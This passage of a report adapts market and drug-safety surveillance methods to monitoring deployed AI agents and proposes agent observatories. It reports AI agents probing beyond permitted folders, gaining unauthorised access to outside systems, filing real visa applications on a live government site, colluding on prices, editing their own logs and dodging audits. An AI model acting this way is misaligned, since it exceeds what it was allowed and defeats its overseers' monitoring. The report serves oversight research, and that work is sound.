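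An AI agent marketplace could easily copy this method. In the example with 10,000 purchasing agents, the lowest price rises from 100 to 110 after six rounds, so a rule that pauses sales after a 10% rise would stop the spiral at that point. But the same agents and pricing software will restart the spiral after the pause unless something changes. The E-mini pause worked because it gave other traders time to notice that the price was too low and buy. In a market where every buyer follows the same instruction, a pause helps only if the operator intervenes during it, for example by capping price changes.

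A pause also needs either a narrow target, such as one product, or a trigger that ordinary variation rarely sets off. The detector in the earlier example produced about 10,000 false alarms a day. Stopping the whole platform for five seconds after each one would close it for nearly 14 hours a day.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC responded to the missing records with the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades in US shares and options. Brokers and exchanges report each order's arrival and any change, routing, cancellation or execution. A record identifies the security, price, quantity, time and firm.

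Each firm numbers orders in its own way, so CAT needs a way to link their records. Suppose a customer orders 1,000 shares, and the broker sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to a second broker, which forwards them to another exchange. At each handover, the sender and the receiver both report the same routing identifier. CAT matches the two reports, joins the sender's order number to the receiver's, and repeats this until it has the whole path from the customer to both exchanges. The trace identifiers that AI developers attach to agents' messages serve the same purpose, but usually only within one company's systems.

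The links show who passed an order to whom, but not always which of two unrelated events came first. Brokers' clocks may be off from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, and an algorithm can place and cancel many orders in that time. Firms also have until the next morning to report, so regulators can use CAT to trace a problem afterward but not to stop it while it is happening.

US share markets averaged about 112 million trades a day in 2025, according to FINRA, and the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) must also store the orders, changes and cancellations behind those trades. Before CAT, FINRA had to combine its own records with separate files from each exchange. FINRA says CAT has "undoubtedly strengthened" the detection of fraud and manipulation. But a FINRA subsidiary runs CAT, so a count of cases solved with and without it would be better evidence than FINRA's own assessment.

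The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in 2010 and adopted the rule requiring it in 2012, but the first full year with comprehensive data on trading volume was 2022. Its annual cost grew from an estimated $55.8 million to more than $248 million, according to the law firm Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life?*.

Much of the trouble came from shared control. FINRA describes a committee of 28 exchanges and associations in which major decisions need 19 votes. Exchanges with the same owner vote together, so as few as two groups can block a decision. FINRA has one vote, although it oversees the more than 40% of US share trading that takes place away from exchanges. FINRA has an interest in changing who controls the system, but the funding record supports its complaint, since the members still had no permanent way to pay for the system eleven years after filing their first funding proposal.

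The SEC approved a funding plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in 2023, and a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. According to Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?*, the court objected that the plan let exchanges pass all their costs on to brokers and that the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The SEC then approved a two-year interim plan, which FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes as splitting the cost of each trade evenly among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

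The SEC also let the operators delete data older than five years to save money, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*. US authorities charged Sarao about two weeks before the crash's fifth anniversary, so the records of a similar case in shares could now be deleted before investigators found it.

Privacy was the other main dispute. CAT originally required brokers to report customers' personal information, and the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to the SEC that members of Congress, investors and brokers were worried about this collection and cyberattacks. The SEC has permanently ended the collection. A stolen copy of the database would now do less harm, but investigators will probably have to ask brokers for the name behind a suspicious order.

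On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). According to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same data to the SEC or a company it chooses, and the SEC would pay CAT's costs with money from Congress. The SEC says its earlier changes have already cut projected annual costs by more than $100 million. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), so CAT was still operating under its old structure at the end of November.

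CAT still would not hold a full record of another Flash Crash, because it doesn't cover futures. Investigators would have to combine its data with the futures exchange's records to trace a fall in prices between the futures and stock markets.

### Looking for collusion among AI agents

Regulators also look for collusion, such as rival firms agreeing to keep prices high. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines which human methods against collusion could work for AI agents. It cites simulations in which simple pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating.

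One proposal is for platforms to log agents' messages, actions and use of shared memory, and for a separate overseer agent with no stake in the outcome to look for suspicious patterns. Audits would take place whenever the overseer found such a pattern, and also at random, so that agents couldn't learn to behave well only when an audit was likely.

Statistical screens of this kind already help investigators look for rigged bids. If three competing firms bid 92, 100 and 108 for a contract, the standard deviation of the bids is about 6.5% of their average. If the firms had agreed who should win, they might bid 100, 101 and 102, and the figure would be about 0.8%. An unusually small spread is therefore a reason to investigate.

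The screen is less useful when the bidders are AI agents. Three honest agents running on the same model might estimate costs in the same way and bid 99, 100 and 101, which also gives 0.8%. Idowu and colleagues call telling coordination from correlation the fundamental challenge for this kind of monitoring. They suggest replaying past episodes under changed conditions. An auditor could, for example, hide the rivals' earlier bids. The bids should then fall if each agent had kept its bid high because it could see the others doing so, and change little if the agents are merely alike. As with replays before release, an auditor in an open marketplace would have difficulty getting hold of other companies' agents.

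Punishment is harder to apply to AI agents. Competition authorities can fine a company and ban its directors, but a developer can easily replace a penalised agent with a slightly altered copy. Idowu and colleagues also describe a simulation in which a penalty for charging more than the market average nearly eliminated collusion. That penalty would do little to stop the price spiral, because all the sellers raise their prices together. At prices of 150, 151 and 152, the most expensive seller charges less than 1% above the average.

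Authorities also use leniency, which rewards the first member of a cartel to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European price cartel. Leniency may not expose an agent that reached a high price by trial and error, because the agent never made an agreement to report and may have no internal record that resembles one.

Monitoring can help colluders if they can see the data. Firms that can see one another's prices can check that everyone is keeping to a deal, so the European Commission made container shipping lines stop publishing planned price rises. If agents' owners pool their records, the detailed data should go to the operator or a regulator, not back to the participants.

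Idowu and colleagues also recommend staged deployment and a human-operated shutdown switch. They acknowledge that their work is mostly conceptual and they haven't tested the full set of proposals, so the paper is more useful for choosing what to test than as evidence of what works.

### What markets have and agent ecosystems lack

CAT, trading halts and collusion investigations all depend on institutions that most agent ecosystems don't have.

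| Feature of US share markets | What it allows | Position for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed participants | A regulator can fine or exclude a known firm | One person can run many agents under different names |
| Standard messages | Records from different firms fit together | Agents exchange free text, and shared logging standards are optional |
| Central venues | 29 exchanges and about 40 other trading systems can record trades, and exchanges can halt them | Some marketplaces could do this, but agents that meet through email or shared files have no common venue |
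| A regulator with access | Investigators can see both sides of a trade | Each company keeps its own logs, and outsiders depend on its cooperation |

Standard messages may be the hardest of these to reproduce. A share order has a price, a quantity and a direction, so software can compare millions of them. An agent's message might contain an offer, a question and a hidden instruction in one paragraph. A common format for the sender and time would make the message traceable but wouldn't show what it meant.

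The gap is smallest in a marketplace that one company runs. Without a new law or its competitors' agreement, the company could require members to register their agents, fix the format of offers and payments, set limits for new agents and pause sales when prices move too far. Agents that pay by card are easier to follow than most because their payments pass through licensed banks in standard formats, although a bank won't see the messages that led to a purchase.

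An audit trail shared by several marketplaces would need someone with the authority to demand data from all of them. Exchanges had a regulator with that authority, and they still spent more than a decade arguing over who should pay for theirs. A marketplace operator therefore has good reason to build its own kill function and trading halts without waiting for a shared audit trail.

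## Precedent: disease and drug-safety surveillance

Market regulators can trace a share trade because firms must report every order, but most agent ecosystems have no such record. Medical investigators are in a similar position and usually work from voluntary reports, partial records and a few closely watched clinics. Medicine also has long experience of harms too rare for a trial to find.

### How doctors found the fault in RotaShield

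Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the late 1990s it killed about 600,000 of them a year worldwide, though only 20 to 40 in the United States. US regulators licensed the first rotavirus vaccine, Wyeth's RotaShield, on 31 August 1998.

The US CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) reports that five of 10,054 vaccinated infants in the trials developed intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 in the control group. Intussusception is a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. The rate was more than twice as high with the vaccine, but six cases are too few to be strong evidence that the vaccine raised the risk. If the vaccine had no effect, chance alone would put at least five of the six cases in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time.

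The trials were too small to settle the question. Researchers later estimated that RotaShield caused one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated, so the trials should have produced only one or two extra cases. Even with no cases at all among the vaccinated infants, the trials could not have ruled out a rate as high as about one in 3,400, by the rule of three.

But doctors did know from the trials what to look for. The vaccine's leaflet listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the CDC's advisers asked for monitoring after approval. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) also got a search term for the condition. VAERS collects reports of illness after vaccination from doctors, manufacturers and families.

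By 7 July 1999, VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. The CDC estimated how many cases would have occurred without the vaccine. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and one week of observation after each dose adds up to about 28,800 infant-years. At the normal rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years, about 15 infants would have fallen ill in those weeks anyway. VAERS had 11 cases from those weeks among infants vaccinated before June, fewer than expected.

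The CDC was worried anyway, because doctors report only some of the cases they see. The timing was also suspicious, since 12 of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose and 13 after the first of the three doses. But doctors are probably more likely to report an illness that starts soon after a vaccination, which makes the timing weaker evidence.

Records that allowed rates to be calculated also suggested a higher risk after vaccination. At Kaiser Permanente, a health-care organisation in northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. In Minnesota, the corresponding rate in the week after vaccination was 292. The two post-vaccination rates are similar, but they are based on one case at Kaiser and three in Minnesota.

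In July the CDC recommended postponing the vaccine, although it said none of this evidence was conclusive. Rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so infants would lose little protection while the CDC waited for better data. Wyeth suspended distribution on 16 July, according to a notice from the US drug regulator, the FDA (1999).

Better data came from a study that Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues described in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (2001). It began on 27 May, after only nine reports. The researchers searched hospital records in 19 states and found 429 infants with intussusception. They matched each one with four healthy infants of the same age born in the same hospital, then checked who had received the vaccine and when. The odds of intussusception 3 to 14 days after a first dose were 21.7 times as high as without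 the vaccine (95% confidence interval 9.6 to 48.9).

This design is called a case-control study. It needs far fewer people than a trial because it starts with the rare cases. About 2,200 infants were enough to measure a risk that a trial with 10,000 vaccinated infants had missed. A marketplace operator could study a rare agent failure in the same way, by collecting every known case, matching each one with four similar successful tasks from the same day, and comparing the models, tools and counterparts involved. This works only if the operator has kept traces of successful tasks as well as failed ones.

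Wyeth withdrew RotaShield on 15 October 1999, and the CDC's advisers dropped their recommendation a week later. But the CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* warned that the decision might not suit countries where rotavirus did more harm. One extra bowel obstruction per 5,000 to 10,000 infants is easier to accept where many infants die of diarrhoea.

Two later vaccines also turned out to carry a risk of intussusception. Their trials each included more than 60,000 infants and found no link, according to *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants*. *Global epidemiology of vaccine-associated intussusception in children and adolescents, 1968 to 2024* reports that monitoring after approval then found one to two extra cases per 100,000 infants. At that rate, vaccinating 35,000 infants in a trial would cause less than one extra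 case on average. The World Health Organization still recommends both vaccines. Monitoring can likewise give an operator of AI agents grounds to withdraw a system or to keep a useful one whose risk is known and small.

### Reports without a denominator

The CDC could estimate how many doses of RotaShield infants had received. Often nobody has such a figure, so regulators compare reports with other reports. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) introduced a simple way to do this. Regulators can use it to check whether one condition makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all other drugs.

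Suppose a database holds 11,000 reports about AI agents, and investigators want to know whether a certain fault is linked to model X:

| | Reports of the fault | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other models | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is

(30 / 1,000) ÷ (100 / 10,000) = 0.03 ÷ 0.01 = 3

The formula in the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a consultation draft, gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 4.5. The agency flagged a drug-condition pair for review when the lower end of the interval was at least 1 and there were at least three cases, so it would have flagged this one.

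The ratio doesn't show how often the fault occurs. If model X had completed three million tasks and all the other models together one million, the reported rate would be 10 per million tasks for X and 100 per million for the others. The ratio would still be 3, even though X's reported rate would be a tenth of the others'.

It doesn't show what causes the fault either. People may use model X mostly for payments, where this fault is easy to notice. Media coverage and legal cases can also change how often people report, and several people may report the same event, according to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*.

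Duplicates can also hide a real problem. Suppose a news story about another model leads 400 people to report the same incident. The other models then have 500 reports of the fault out of 10,400, and the ratio for model X falls from 3 to 0.6.

This method would be poor at finding group failures. A price spiral raises prices for every buyer, whichever model their agents use, so the ratio for each model would stay close to 1. Comparing marketplaces instead of models would help if the spiral affected only one marketplace, but few buyers would report paying a few dollars too much.

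Even for single drugs, the ratio produces many signals that don't lead to the discovery of a new side effect. Evans and colleagues tested it on 15 new drugs and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, 13% probably came from the disease the drug was treating, and 17% needed further work. Researchers often don't do that work. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, searched for studies confirming any of 56 suspected side effects that other researchers had found with such ratios, and found none. Regulators may have checked some without publishing the results.

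A shared database of agent incidents could easily produce hundreds of such leads. Following them up, as Murphy and colleagues did using hospital records, would require staff and access to companies' logs.

### Linked records and repeated looks

Follow-up is much quicker when an organisation already holds linked records. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the CDC runs with several large US health-care organisations, links their members' vaccinations to later diagnoses. Unlike VAERS, it includes vaccinated children who stayed well, so researchers can calculate rates.

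*Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants*, a study of the later vaccines in three health plans, identified possible cases through billing and diagnosis codes, then checked them against medical records. An operator that uses a language model to search for failed tasks would likewise need people to read a sample of the traces to check the results.

For new vaccines, the Datalink repeats its analysis every week so that a problem comes to light early. But every look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. With the usual 5% threshold, a harmless vaccine has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm in a single analysis. With five evenly spaced analyses of the accumulating data, the chance is about 14%, and with 20 it is about 25%. (It would be 64% if the 20 analyses used entirely separate data.)

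The Datalink's statisticians therefore use a sequential test, in which the threshold allows for all the looks they plan to take. One common version works like this:

1. Before starting, they choose the condition to watch for, the number of days after vaccination that count, and how long to keep looking.
2. Each week, they use past rates and the number of doses so far to calculate E, the number of cases to expect if the vaccine does no harm. They also count O, the cases that have occurred.
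3. If O is larger than E, they calculate a score, O × ln(O/E) − (O − E), which measures how much better an increased risk explains the data than chance does.
4. They raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm, over the whole period, at 5%.

Suppose a company expects 10 mistaken payments in a year from a new version of its agent if the version is no worse than the old one. For a year of monitoring, the company raises an alarm when the score reaches about 3.5. After five months, it expects about four mistaken payments. If it has seen 10, the score is 10 × ln(2.5) − 6 ≈ 3.2, which is below the threshold. With 11, the score is 4.1, and the company raises an alarm. A company that looked at the data only once, at that moment, could have raised an alarm at nine, so checking every week means waiting for two more mistaken payments.

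Correcting for repeated looks at the data isn't always worthwhile. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial of RotaTeq, one of the vaccines that followed RotaShield. The trial included about 70,000 infants, and a safety board could stop it if too many cases occurred in the vaccinated group. The designers did not correct the stopping rule for repeated looks because they wanted to protect the infants in the trial.

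In simulations, this rule would have stopped the trial of a safe vaccine only 6% of the time, probably because the designers expected only about eight cases, which leaves few opportunities for a false alarm. It would have caught a vaccine as risky as RotaShield 85% to 91% of the time. Similarly, an operator that can pause a new agent for an hour with little disruption may prefer an alarm that comes early but is sometimes wrong, while one that would have to close a whole marketplace needs the stricter test.

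A sequential test also covers only the problems its designers chose in advance. An operator could add more measures, but 1,000 of them would still give about 50 false alarms a year, even with a properly corrected 5% threshold for each. Open-ended reports are better for finding unexpected problems, which are better checked with linked records.

### Sentinel sites and Google Flu Trends

Health agencies can follow an outbreak without counting every case, because they need to know how quickly the number of cases is changing. They often rely on sentinel sites, a small number of chosen clinics or hospitals that report in the same way every week. In the United States, clinics tell the CDC how many patients they saw and how many had flu-like symptoms, so the CDC can tell a rise in flu from a busy week. It compares the share of patients with symptoms to the usual level for the season and investigates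 if it is too high.

India introduced rotavirus vaccine state by state from 2016, with independent monitoring at sentinel hospitals. According to NEJM Journal Watch, investigators compared children under two who had intussusception at these hospitals with children admitted for other reasons. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* found no increased risk within 21 days of a dose in three Indian states. The trials before approval had been too small to check for this risk.

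A sentinel site for agents could be a marketplace or code repository whose operator keeps full traces and publishes the same few counts every week. Suppose 200 of 10,000 marketplaces and repositories take part, and a malicious instruction reaches sites at random. Once it has reached 35 sites, the chance that at least one is a sentinel is about 50%, and once it has reached about 150, the chance is 95%. Choosing busy sites would probably give earlier warning, but their figures would overstate how common the problem is elsewhere. If only volunteers take part, the network may consist mostly of careful operators.

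An alternative to sentinel sites is to use data that a company already has. Google tried this with Google Flu Trends, which it launched in 2008 to estimate flu levels from people's Google searches. It could report almost immediately, while the CDC's figures took a week or more.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) examines what went wrong with Google's flu estimates. Google's developers had picked the search terms that best matched 1,152 data points from a pool of 50 million, so some terms were bound to fit by coincidence. The system missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the normal season. From August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figure. A simple projection from three-week-old CDC data would have been more accurate.

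Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google had also changed the search behavior it was measuring. For example, its search engine had begun to suggest related health searches, which could raise the number of flu searches without any increase in flu. Moltbook's operators did something similar when they told agents to check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. Anyone using the number of posts to measure how agents influence one another would have seen a jump unrelated to influence.

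Lazer and colleagues got better estimates by combining the search data with older CDC figures than by using either alone. Likewise, someone who tracks agent failures through posts on X should regularly check the trend against a random sample of traces that people have read, and adjust it when the two differ.

### Studying agents as a population of patients

*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) applied these ideas to agents directly, using a cohort study modeled on the Nurses' Health Study. A cohort study starts with a defined group, records what its members do, and follows them to see who has a bad outcome. The Nurses' Health Study recorded smoking among more than 100,000 American nurses and later compared their rates of stroke by smoking status. Because a cohort's size is known, it provides the denominator that incident reports lack.

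Jiang and Colditz enrolled 200 agents, built on nine models from five developers, and gave each one the same 18 data-analysis tasks in a closed environment. The agents completed all 3,600 tasks. The instructions listed the files each task needed and said the other files in the folder weren't part of it. The researchers used two labels, neither of which implies a motive. They called it curiosity if an agent opened one of the other files in the folder, and probing if it went beyond the folder, for example by searching the rest of the system or trying something the environment blocked.

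Agents showed curiosity in 23% of tasks and probed in 18%. Agents that had opened an unneeded file earlier in a task had 1.96 times the odds of probing compared with agents that had not, after adjusting for the model, the task and how far into the task they were. For an agent that would otherwise probe in 15% of tasks, this would mean probing in about 26%. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.08 to 3.55, so the link could be very weak or quite strong.

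If curiosity causes probing, preventing it would avoid about a quarter of the probing, according to Jiang and Colditz. But some agents may explore more than others, and then hiding the extra files would stop the curiosity without reducing the probing. Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the later twelve, while probing stayed at 17% to 19%. This doesn't settle the question, because even if curiosity did cause a quarter of the probing, a fall of that size would have reduced probing by only about a tenth, which is too little for this study to rule out.

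A randomised experiment could settle whether extra files lead agents to probe. Epidemiologists had to observe smokers because assigning people to smoke would have been unethical. Jiang and Colditz favour only observing agents for a different reason: an agent told to be curious shows obedience, not curiosity. But researchers could put the extra files in a randomly chosen half of the folders without mentioning them to the agents. If probing were equally common in both halves, limiting access to files would be a poor remedy.

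The study also doesn't measure group behaviour, because the agents worked separately in an artificial environment. Jiang and Colditz state that their findings show what the design can estimate, not how deployed agents behave. They suggest that similar methods could track deployed agents, as cohort studies already track approved drugs.

To study a group, researchers would have to treat contact with other agents as the exposure. Epidemiologists do this for infections by following households after one member falls ill and counting how many others catch the disease. Researchers could follow every agent that received a message from an affected agent, count how many took up the bad instruction, and estimate the reproduction number from the result. They would need records from every company whose agents were in contact.

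Jiang and Colditz used fixed rules to score each command, which avoided one common problem. A separate language model agreed with the rules on more than 98% of tasks, and a person who checked 50 tasks agreed on all of them. Such rules are harder to write for judgements like whether advice was sound.

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a standard record for that kind of judgement. The proposal takes its inspiration from the research of Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who linked smoking to lung cancer decades before anyone knew the molecular mechanism. Whenever an expert such as a doctor or lender consults an AI system, software would fill in eight fields, including the request, the recommendation, the reasons for it, and whether the expert overrode it. A language model would score how well the recommendation fits the relevant policy and evidence. Institutions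 could then look for kinds of advice that often score badly.

The case for a standard record is good. Tempest-Walters points out that researchers could reliably link cholesterol to heart disease only after the CDC got laboratories to measure it the same way. Reports about agents from different companies will be as hard to compare if each company defines a failure differently.

The evidence for this record is limited so far. In a small demonstration, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro twice scored 57 treatment plans for 19 fictional patients. It gave the same policy score both times for 84% of the plans and the same evidence score for 81%. The scores are therefore fairly repeatable, but they may not be right. For example, Gemini gave GPT-4's plans a higher average evidence score than those of a board of specialists, partly because the specialists drew on evidence that wasn't in the guideline Gemini was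 using. The proposal also covers only one expert and one AI system at a time, so describing a group would require more fields, such as which other agents contributed.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

The most obvious difference is that agents can be copies. Jiang and Colditz compare an agent's model to a person's genes, but thousands of agents can share the same model. Their data covers 200 agents but only nine models, so anyone using it to study what kinds of model probe more would have only nine observations. Copies also don't behave identically. In a second study by Jiang and Colditz, of 106 agents, when two agents on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. Researchers therefore need many models to learn about models in general, and many agents on each model to learn how much copies vary.

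Copying also lets investigators rerun an agent from the same starting point, which doctors cannot do with a patient, and lets a company that finds a fault in its own agents correct all of them in a day.

Another problem is that an AI model may be replaced before a study of it ends. RotaShield stayed the same from May 1999, when Murphy and colleagues began their study, to October, when the CDC's advisers made their decision. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra in less than three months, so a five-month study of it would have ended after its successor was in use. Investigators can at least record the version of the model, tools and instructions with every case to avoid mixing up different products. They can also prepare the study in advance, with agreed definitions and access to logs, and start it as soon as the first reports arrive.

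Attackers can also learn how agent monitoring works and avoid it, whereas a bowel obstruction doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching for it. Lazer and colleagues had already warned that people manipulate data once they know that others rely on it, as when political campaigns try to make a candidate trend on Twitter.

Reports are especially easy to fake. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports on a model concern a certain fault, the same 1% share as for other models. If a competitor files 20 false reports of that fault, the ratio of the model's share to the other models' share rises from 1 to 2.9. Requiring a trace with each report would make this harder, though attackers can fake traces too. Sentinel sites are harder to manipulate if attackers don't know which ones they are, but outside researchers can't check the quality of secret sites.

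## Proposals for shared observatories of deployed agents

Medical surveillance depends on standing bodies that define what counts as a case, collect records and pay people to follow up warnings. Several groups have proposed an equivalent for AI agents. Here, an observatory is a standing body or system that collects and analyses data on deployed agents from more than one source.

### Four designs

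The proposals differ mainly in who holds the data and who can do something about a warning.

| Design | Who holds the data | What others see | Who may act | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A platform operator watches its own venue | The operator | What the operator chooses to publish | The operator, inside its venue | The operator, through its fees |
| Firms volunteer pooled statistics | Each firm keeps its own records | Totals and incident summaries | Each firm, over its own agents | The member firms |
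| A government body has access rights | The government body | Its published findings | The body, as far as the law allows | Taxpayers |
| An independent group uses public data | The group | Most of the data and findings | Nobody directly, since the group can only warn | Foundations, perhaps with governments |

Reid and colleagues suggest using the first design when agents meet in one venue, but the venue's operator has a conflict of interest. An operator that takes a 10% commission earns $10 on a $100 sale and $15 on a $150 sale, so a price spiral raises its income until buyers leave. Members could reduce the conflict by requiring the operator to publish agreed measures, such as how closely sellers' prices move together.

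Firms that pool their statistics have to consider competition law. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that leading developers could coordinate on safety. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Sharing fault counts is much less worrying than sharing prices, but firms may still want a regulator's approval first.

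In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024), Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argued that governments should connect information about how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and other effects follow. The information on use would make it possible to calculate incident rates.

Governments may not have the capacity to run shared observatories. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the US body that assesses AI models receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

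The Centre for Long-Term Resilience already runs the independent Loss of Control Observatory using public posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that others can build this kind of monitoring "entirely outside of government and intelligence communities" and without partnerships with AI companies.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose a larger version after interviewing 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and human rights investigation. Governments, AI safety institutes, universities and individual analysts would all contribute to an international body, described as "not a regulatory body, not an incident response mechanism". It would need about $50 million over its first two to three years, mostly from foundations. That would pay for about 100 days of OpenAI's review of its agents' unauthorised activity, which The Indian Express reports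 was costing more than $500,000 a day.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are untested and that the most useful records belong to cloud providers and AI companies. The proposed body, like the Loss of Control Observatory, would look for AI systems that escape human control, so it would probably miss a price spiral.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has proposed a warning scale from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental failure of control). IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the summer's incidents at Level 2 because agents had reached real systems and several signs all pointed to the unauthorised acquisition of resources. A shared scale would help different observers compare warnings, though this one covers only loss of control.

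None of the existing efforts appears to measure exchanges between different companies' agents. To do that, any of the four designs would need agent identifiers, a common record format, a denominator for calculating rates, and protection for people who report problems.

### Identifying the agents

If three companies each record a visit from a suspicious agent, an observatory needs to know whether it was the same agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It suggested that companies supplying computing power or tools could help extend these measures to agents that people run themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) described shared systems for linking actions to agents and their users, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harmful actions.

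Some identifiers already exist. Mastercard's Agent Pay, described by Reid and colleagues, lets the shop and the banks on both sides of a payment recognise that an agent made the purchase. On the open internet, nobody is in a position to issue identifiers that everyone would trust. Reid and colleagues compare this with website security, where a free service called Let's Encrypt made certificates nearly universal. A company can issue identifiers to its own agents, but it has little reason to issue them to anyone else's.

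An identifier also has to be traceable to an accountable owner. Otherwise one owner can register a thousand agents that vouch for one another, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. This would corrupt the agents' reputations and also an observatory's statistics, because behaviour specific to one owner's agents would look like a trend.

Cancelling an identifier is difficult too, because without a central provider the issuer can't reliably tell everyone who might check it. Current decentralised systems therefore make identifiers expire quickly. An attacker who takes over an agent can use an identifier that lasts a day for up to a day, but if identifiers last only an hour, an issuer serving 100,000 agents has to renew 2.4 million of them a day.

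### Records and rates that others can compare

Companies can pool records only if they record the same things. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* explains that OpenTelemetry now has shared conventions for AI applications. Two companies that follow them can at least count the same units.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes a gateway between agents and their tools. The gateway labels each action with the delegation it serves and converts it into a common format, without reading the agent's prompts or the contents of its messages. If a purchasing agent has requests from two other agents, the label should show which request a payment was for. Because the gateway runs outside the agent, an agent that altered its own log would not change the gateway's copy. Chetan Arora told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly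 likely to miss agents editing their own logs.

Incident reports are further from a common format. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents that Manifold, which sells security for AI agents, compiled up to 30 October 2026. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and only 24% fully disclosed the root cause. The median time from an incident's first action to its disclosure was 70 days. Manifold benefits from concern about AI agents, but others can check its figures against the public disclosures.

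Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* suggests a standard record for near misses as well as harm, covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment steps, and the effects. The boundary field would be blank for a price spiral. An observatory of group behaviour would also need to record which other agents took part, how they were connected, and the prior state of the shared environment.

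Rates are also comparable only if their denominators measure the same thing. IST reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. According to Eurasia Review, the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. The second rate is about 1,900 times the first, but the institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. A rate is hard to interpret without a description of the conditions that produced it.

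There is also no agreed unit for counting faults. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that one model call is too small a unit, while recording an agent's entire path is resource-intensive. An error may also show up long after its cause, as when an outdated memory at step 3 leads to a failure at step 18. The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose firm A reports 20 faults per 1,000 tasks and firm B reports 1 per 1,000 model calls. If each of B's tasks takes 50 calls, and each fault affects a different task, B has 50 faults per 1,000 tasks, which is worse than A's 20.

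### Protecting people who report

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits. Some companies report voluntarily. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in October that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website in May and August. The model found the real form after a practice form failed to load.

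Companies that expect fines or bad publicity will probably report less. US aviation addresses this by letting pilots and other workers send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. An agent observatory could offer similar terms, with exceptions for deliberate harm, and keep its staff separate from those who enforce the law.

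Agents might also report problems. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) covers a new hotline that encourages agents to report one another. An operator should treat such reports only as leads, since an attacker could instruct many agents to accuse a competitor's agents.

### A federated count

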